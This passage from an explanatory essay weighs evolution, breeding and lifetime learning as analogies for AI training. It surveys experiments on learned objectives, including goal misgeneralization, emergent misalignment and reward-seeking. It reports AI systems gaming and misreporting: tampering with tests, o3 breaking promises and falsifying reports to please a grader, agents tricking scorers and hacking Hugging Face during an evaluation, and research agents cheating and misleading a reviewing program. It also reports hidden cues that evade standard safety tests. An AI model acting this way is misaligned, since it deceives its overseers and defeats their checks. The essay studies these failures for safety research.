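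Steering works only if the learner receives corrections. Byrnes gives the example of a hermit writing a book. The brain's innate circuits don't understand language, so they can't tell whether a phrase is clever. Other people's reactions would eventually show the writer which phrases impressed them, but a hermit may spend years pursuing clever phrases that nobody else would enjoy. An AI that developers keep correcting is like a writer who has company, while one that learns for a long time with fixed weights and no outside check is more like the hermit.

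### What dogs can tell us

A January 2026 blog post argued that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the text a model learns from and the situations in which it earns rewards. Over roughly 10,000 years with humans, dogs have developed a strong hormonal response to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. Breeders wanted good companions, so it would be odd to call the result a failure because dogs don't try to maximise their fitness.

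The blogger thinks that developers have two advantages over breeders. Breeders have to wait for a useful mutation, but gradient descent adjusts each weight in a useful direction. A language model can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, which nobody could breed into a dog's genome. The blogger acknowledges, though, that a model can represent an idea without caring about it. A model may identify a distressed user's belief as irrational and still agree with it, if training rewarded answers that users enjoy.

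Breeding also resembles training because breeders and developers can decide to reward only the behaviour they want, whereas people learning within a lifetime can't choose what their own brains reward. Some people's brains reward bullying or cheating.

But dogs have never had the huge increase in options that humans have had since the savannah and that a very capable AI might have. A loyal dog can't drug its owner or build a replacement. The blogger concedes that a superintelligent dog might fill the world with ideal owners who play with dogs all day and have no need of us. Dogs are evidence that careful selection can produce good behaviour in homes and fields, but not that the behaviour would survive such a change.

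The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers a closer analogy, a thought experiment in which people breed humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He thinks the bred humans would probably keep these traits across the range of things that humans now do. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the programme carefully, it might fail only at abilities far beyond ours. This is somewhat encouraging, but it assumes that the breeders know what to look for.

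A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, used tigers to illustrate how selection can leave some traits unchecked. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so bright orange fur hardly hurts the tiger's hunting. The fur is conspicuous to humans, but human eyesight didn't determine which tigers caught prey. Similarly, an AI's training can leave it with any trait that the developers don't check. Even breeders who knew exactly which flat-faced dogs they wanted ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe.

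Another participant answered that neural networks vary less freely than this suggests, because training tends to find simple solutions that fit the data. That makes the outcome less arbitrary, but the simplest solution may still be wrong. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, "go to something red" may well be simpler to learn than "go to a door".

### MacAskill's list

MacAskill's 2025 review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares argued that AI training differs from human evolution in ways that count against their pessimism. Evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He added several things that developers can do and natural selection could not. Gillen sorted them by how they might help:

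| Developers can | This might help them to |
|---|---|
| Test an AI in many environments, including ones designed to make it misbehave | Spot unwanted goals |
| Look inside it with interpretability tools | Spot unwanted goals |
| Shape one mind in detail, instead of choosing among random genomes | Correct unwanted goals |
| Train against a general desire for power or self-replication | Correct unwanted goals |

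The last item matters because natural selection strongly favours creatures that replicate. *The Selfish Machine* similarly argues that aliens that evolved might well be as selfish and hungry for power as humans are, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces cooperation only under special conditions. Optimists reply that AI training differs from evolution on exactly this point. But even if training never directly rewarded power, Soares's argument about shutdown would still apply, because it covers an AI with almost any goal.

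Gillen's main answer is that the list covers the whole process of developing an AI, whereas he compares only a single training run to evolution. Better testing might let developers catch a bad result, but the result would still have surprised them.

This works for testing and interpretability, which require someone to inspect the model. It works less well for detailed shaping, because gradient descent adjusts every weight whether or not anyone is watching. That is a difference from natural selection within a single run, but it doesn't make the resulting goal predictable. The agent that pursues red things scores perfectly in the original mazes, so even a very precise training method would have no error to correct.

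### Which comparison supports which conclusion

Evolution is the right comparison for the weak claim that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. One real example is enough to show this, even though genomes differ from brains. But evolution is a poor guide to how predictable an AI's goals would be. Natural selection could shape human wants only through genomes that build reward circuits and learning rules, so much of the unpredictability in those wants came from the learning that followed.

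Lifetime learning is the better comparison for how particular rewards turn into particular goals. It suggests that goals are partly predictable. Someone who knew which rewards a child's brain supplies could guess that the child would come to like sweets and company, but not that the child would grow up to collect stamps. As Ev discovered, such predictions get worse when people gain new technology and more control over their surroundings. The comparison fails in one important respect, because parents, unlike AI developers, cannot redesign a child's reward circuits after seeing how the last child turned out.

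Breeding is a good analogy for what people can achieve by choosing which behaviour to reward, checking the results and trying again. Breeders can predict the traits they select for, at least in the conditions where they keep their animals. They are much worse at predicting side effects, and we can learn almost nothing from their experience about animals far more capable than their breeders.

Some of the pessimists' case doesn't depend on whether training resembles evolution, breeding or learning within a lifetime. One reader of *The evolution argument sucks* argued, without mentioning evolution, that a network with a huge number of weights can reach a low loss in many different ways, and that the loss alone isn't enough to tell which one training has found. So without studying the network further, nobody can confidently predict what it will do in situations unlike those in its training.

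## What do experiments on AI models show about learned objectives?

Researchers have begun to study trained networks directly by examining their internals and testing them in situations unlike their training. The results have different implications for the weak and strong versions of the argument from evolution. The weak version is that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another, and the strong version is that training a very capable AI will by default end in catastrophe.

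### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million steps. The network's design let it run three rounds of computation before each move, but didn't include a planning algorithm or a model of how boxes move.

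Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did much better than probes that saw only the board, so the network itself had probably worked out its future moves. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

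The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five steps, the extra computation made the arrows match the player's later moves more closely.

A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried changing the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and the pattern for the direction of the long route to its activity at the start of that route. They counted a success if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally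 choose. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns from random probes.

| Layer changed | Player's route, learned pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between probes, but the learned patterns did better on average in every comparison. The network's plans therefore help cause its moves.

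### Is there an objective behind the plans?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning procedure in another network of the same design. They could read its plans without probes because particular memory channels each stood for a direction of movement. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 channels that did not store routes reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

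The network starts a plan by activating squares next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each route square by square. An obstacle produces negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it. If two routes would send the same box in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that searches for options that score highly on an internal objective. They argue that activity along a route works somewhat like a value function because it rises near targets, falls near obstacles and determines which route the network selects.

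This value function differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. A score that copied the training reward would favour a six-step route over a ten-step route by 0.4, but the network's activity does not reflect the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

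There is strong evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence that it represents an objective. It compares pieces of route where they conflict, and its preferences among them are spread over the weights that start, extend and suppress those pieces. Taufeeque and colleagues do not identify a separate goal, such as "all boxes on targets", against which the network scores finished plans. Whether it counts as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads that definition.

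Either way, the result gives some support to the weak argument. It shows that training on reward can produce a planner whose preferences differ from that reward, although here the difference is harmless. It doesn't support the strong argument, because a preference for routes that connect quickly isn't evidence of what a far more capable system would prefer. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

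### The coin and the wall

A learned objective can differ from the training objective in more visible ways. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

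The coin did have some influence. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed them less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

The agents' training used two components, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates value. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, whereas an actor seeking the positions the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The reward had been for coins, the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. Anyone describing this agent's objective therefore has to specify which part they mean, as with the macaque and its fig.

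Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the red-door scenario that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn proxies such as collecting keys because these give more frequent feedback than the real objective. They compare this to people caring about food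 and love instead of descendants.

These results support the weak argument as far as behaviour goes. They don't show that the agents planned, because an agent can move right out of habit. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The same experiments count somewhat against the strong argument, because the failure in CoinRun was easy to correct. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. To correct these failures, the developers also had to know that the position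 of the reward was the problem.

### Same reward, different prompt

Narrow training can give language models much broader dispositions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Models rewarded for this went on to misbehave more widely. The researchers reduced the effect by saying in the training prompt that cheating was allowed, a technique called *inoculation prompting*.

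The reward is the same with either prompt. Suppose a model gets one point whenever the tests pass, and it edits the tests. One plausible explanation of why the two models behave differently later is that training strengthens a tendency to cheat someone who wanted working code under the ordinary prompt, but a tendency to do what the user has permitted under the altered one. Even if that explanation is wrong, a developer who knew only the reward function could not have predicted which disposition would result.

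This supports the weak argument, since nobody rewarded the wider misbehaviour. It gives less support to the strong argument, because developers can choose what a prompt says about the behaviour they reward, whereas the macaque's ancestors evolved without any such explanation of what eating a fig meant.

But the technique may hide some of the misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour and tested the technique alongside two other remedies, mixing in harmless examples and training on harmless examples afterwards. All three made the models look much better on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training.

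In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, either plainly or with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like code.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
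| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the template, the figures were at most 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. The cue could also be a topic. After training on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the sentence used to excuse bad behaviour during inoculation prompting later triggered that behaviour. Similar sentences also triggered it, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic used the technique. The experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in Anthropic's training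 remains uncertain.

Hidden cues give some support to one premise of the strong argument, that a mismatch can go unnoticed until circumstances change, but they don't show that it must. Dubiński and colleagues found the cues by looking for features of the training data. Developers can do the same if they know which part of the data was bad.

Narrow reward does not always change a model so thoroughly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained models to follow a written set of principles, then rewarded them for breaking those principles. Outside the rewarded behaviour, the models' original character eroded only partly. However, models that learned to answer harmful requests produced more reasoning about why their rules did not apply than a model without the character training. Varying the reasons the models were given for following the rules made no meaningful difference. An earlier disposition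 can thus partly survive a reward that opposes it, which makes it harder to infer a model's goals from its latest reward alone. This result fits the weak argument but provides little evidence about the strong one.

### Do models pursue the reward itself?

Turner argued that a system trained on reward need not pursue reward. Whether some systems do so anyway is hard to test, because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers want will behave the same as long as the developers score them correctly. Telling the model that the grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards something other than what the developers want doesn't work well, because some models recognise this as a test and choose the option they think the testers hope to see.

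Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader by further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader rewarded. The documents did not show any AI acting on this information. In early trials, models sometimes inferred that if the grader liked a style of code, users or developers must like it too. The researchers solved this by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences, and training a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. They measured reward-seeking as

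gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, while one that always does what the grader wants has a gap of 100 percentage points.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. One set of documents had the grader rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanting honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models broke their promise at these rates:

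| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, while its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

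They also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the models chose between two ways of writing a list, the reward-hacking training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something more general than those specific cheats.

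Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably. A gap near zero in another model might therefore mean only that the documents did not change its beliefs.

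Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that changing how its Claude Fable 5 model internally represented the grader altered the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. They spent days trying to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry with the AI evaluation organisation METR.

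Unlike humans shaped by evolution, a reward-seeking model pursues something very close to what its training favoured. It resembles a person who works out what would increase their genetic fitness and then does it. These results don't support the weak argument, and they give a reason not to assume that training always leaves a system with some unrelated goal. They are also bad news for developers, because a grader's score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a failure of outer alignment.

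The results partly support one premise of the strong argument. If a model is honest only because it expects the grader to check, honest answers in a test are weak evidence about what it will do when nobody is checking. The method can't show whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, as a deceptively aligned model would. It also can't show how much damage the model would do.

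### Correcting known failures

The strong argument assumes that developers will not find and correct mismatches in time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten familiar failures, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model that showed it. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to train the model on the test questions or to have it copy a stronger model's behaviour.

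Several tests measured each failure, and the score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the retraining achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests. One very small share lowers this mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17.

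For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But the failures did not disappear, and in two experiments on sycophancy the full team of agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

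The agents also outperformed the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans because they had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Another experiment is closer to the situation that worries pessimists, in which people must correct a model more capable than their tools. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The two models were close in capability, so this is only weak evidence about correcting a system far beyond human abilities.

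These results count against the strong argument in cases where people already know what the failure is and have several good tests for it. Several tests were necessary because improving a model on only one did not improve it on the others. As with the red doors, there were too many ways for a model to score well on a single measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their corrections lasted through extensive further reinforcement learning, the kind of training during which o3 became more inclined to side with the grader. A correction could also leave misbehaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, as Dubiński and colleagues found with other remedies.

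The agents themselves sometimes cheated, and Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases among 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents imitated the test format or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

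*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every agent were honest. Much alignment research involves questions without a clear test, such as whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. AI agents working on these questions could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that others already knew how to measure.

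One proposal for failures that nobody has measured is to train a model on the records of earlier generations of AI to predict what will go wrong in the next. The model would have to learn from failures that people had noticed, so it might be least reliable at predicting the kind that people tend to miss.
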